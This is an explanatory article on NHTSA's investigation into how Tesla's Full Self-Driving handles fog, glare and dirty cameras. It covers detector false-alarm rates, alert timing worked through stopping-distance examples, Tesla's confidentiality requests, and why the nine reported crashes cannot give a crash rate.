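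A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose that visibility is dangerously poor in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and that a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Drivers soon learn to ignore such a warning. If the car also brakes at each alarm, the car behind may hit it, whereas a false alarm from Valeo's soiling detector only wasted washing water.

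NHTSA is looking into this trade-off. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, it asked Tesla how many correct and false detections two versions of the detector produced, where the company set the thresholds, and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training data contained. It also asked what Tesla did to reduce false braking and whether those changes made the detector miss more real cases.

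### How early a warning has to come

In its July letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off.

A constructed example shows why a second or two matters. A car travels at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) into a fog bank, and a stopped truck is 150 m ahead. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The distance needed to stop is

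30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 7) = 45 + 64 = 109 m

With an immediate alert, the car stops 41 m short of the truck. At 30 m/s it covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so a longer delay in the alert causes a collision. If the alert comes after 2.5 seconds, the car is only 75 m from the truck. It travels another 45 m before the driver brakes, then hits the truck at about 22 m/s.

This driver reacts quickly, but someone who has been looking at a phone first has to understand what is wrong, so the type of alert matters more. According to the July letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A silent yellow message may be less annoying when the alarm is false, but a driver looking out of the side window can easily miss it.

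### Fog, glare and dirt on the glass

NHTSA's evidence concerns airborne conditions and lighting much more than dirt on the cameras. Its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", and gives airborne obscurants and light sources as examples. Rain and darkness don't automatically count, because wipers and headlights can handle them. Mud that the wipers can remove would presumably be excluded too. In its July letter, NHTSA uses the same definition and requests performance figures for fog, smoke and glare, but not for a dirty camera.

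In terms of the image model I = T × S + L, fog and a greasy film both reduce the transmission T and add scattered light L. But in fog, the transmission depends on the distance d to the object:

T = e^(−β × d)

where β describes how dense the fog is. If β is 0.03 per metre, 55% of the light from a car 20 m away gets through, 22% from one at 50 m and 5% from one at 100 m. The road just in front of the bonnet can look almost normal while a stopped truck is invisible. A film on the glass reduces the contrast of near and distant objects by the same proportion. It also travels with the car, whereas a car can leave a fog bank.

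Sun glare is harder to classify. The light comes from outside, but a dirty windshield scatters much more of it into the camera than a clean one does. Tesla's forward cameras sit behind the windshield, and the wipers can't remove a film from the inside of it. Some of the crashes attributed to glare may therefore also have involved dirty glass, but NHTSA's summaries don't describe the condition of the glass.

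On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve faint differences in brightness that ordinary processing discards, but they can't recover detail where the sun has saturated the sensor or mud blocks the view. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have this capability.

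The July letter mentions contamination only briefly. It refers to Tesla's December 2024 release notes for FSD version 13.2.1, which mention improved camera cleaning and the handling of occlusions. NHTSA asks what changed, why, and whether the change reduced crashes. Cleaning could help with dirt on the outside of the glass, but not with fog or low sun.

### What Tesla has told drivers and the agency

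Tesla's owner's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive whenever they use FSD. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, cited this instruction in a 2025 email questioning a feature that she feared would encourage drowsy drivers to switch on FSD. Some of the company's public statements give a different impression. In the July letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks the company whether each statement is accurate. Musk was replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

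The driver must take over when the cameras fail, but NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they were responsible for intervening.

Most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA are confidential. With its first reply, the company sent a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), in which it asked the agency to withhold the marked information permanently, arguing that competitors could use it to improve their technology. Tesla made a similar *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) for a presentation on photon counting. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply has no public version.

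The company did the same with its robotaxis, which were to carry paying passengers in Austin, Texas. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reports that NHTSA wanted to assess how Tesla's system would react to reduced visibility. Tesla marked all its answers as confidential, according to InsideEVs.

Outsiders therefore know Tesla's position mostly from NHTSA's summaries and questions. Tesla submitted a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the supporting tests and internal messages. Radar works well in fog, but without seeing the document, outsiders cannot tell whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

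### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

A car that can't see well enough has three main options, and NHTSA has asked Tesla when FSD uses each of them. Slowing down is often the most useful. At 15 m/s, half the speed in the fog example, the same driver needs 39 m to stop instead of 109 m. Slower driving also gives the software more images of each stretch of road. But slowing down can be dangerous if the driver behind can't see the car or doesn't expect it to slow.

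Handing control to the driver relies on the driver seeing better than the camera. In fog or low sun, the driver's view may be nearly as bad, although the driver can notice the fog and take over without an alert. When there is mud on a camera, the driver can still see the road well but has no reason to suspect that the camera can't. An alert is therefore more important than in fog, and the handover is more likely to succeed.

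Stopping is the simplest option for a robot arm. If its gripper moves at 0.2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it stops within 1 cm, and it can usually wait until somebody has wiped the lens. Stopping while pouring water may make a mess, but few tasks become dangerous when interrupted. A car that stops in its lane in fog, however, becomes an obstacle for the next car, so it has to keep driving with the same poor images until it reaches a safe place.

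A robot arm in a kitchen or warehouse, however, often has nobody watching it who could take over within seconds. Its software has to stop the arm without human help, which would require a more reliable detector than SALT's.

### Why nine crashes don't give a crash rate

Calculating FSD's crash rate in poor visibility requires the distance it has driven in those conditions. Nine crashes would be one per million miles if FSD had driven 9 million miles in fog and glare, or one per 100 million if it had driven 900 million, and the published evidence doesn't rule out either. Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million cars gives about three per million cars, which is almost no help in estimating the risk.

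NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would show how far FSD has driven in total. It did not ask Tesla to separate those miles by visibility, so the answer will not show how far FSD has driven in reduced visibility. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla's general safety statistics don't provide these figures either, and Senator Markey's office (2026) called them misleading and incomplete in a letter to NHTSA, citing an investigation by Reuters.

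Even a reliable rate for fog and glare would not apply to dirty cameras. To measure the effect of dirt, testers would have to drive the same car towards a dummy vehicle on a closed track, at the same speed and in the same light, with clean glass on some runs and dirty glass on others. They could then compare the distances at which FSD detected the dummy and warned the driver. NHTSA has not published such a test. Electrek reports that an engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing, so the agency could still run one.
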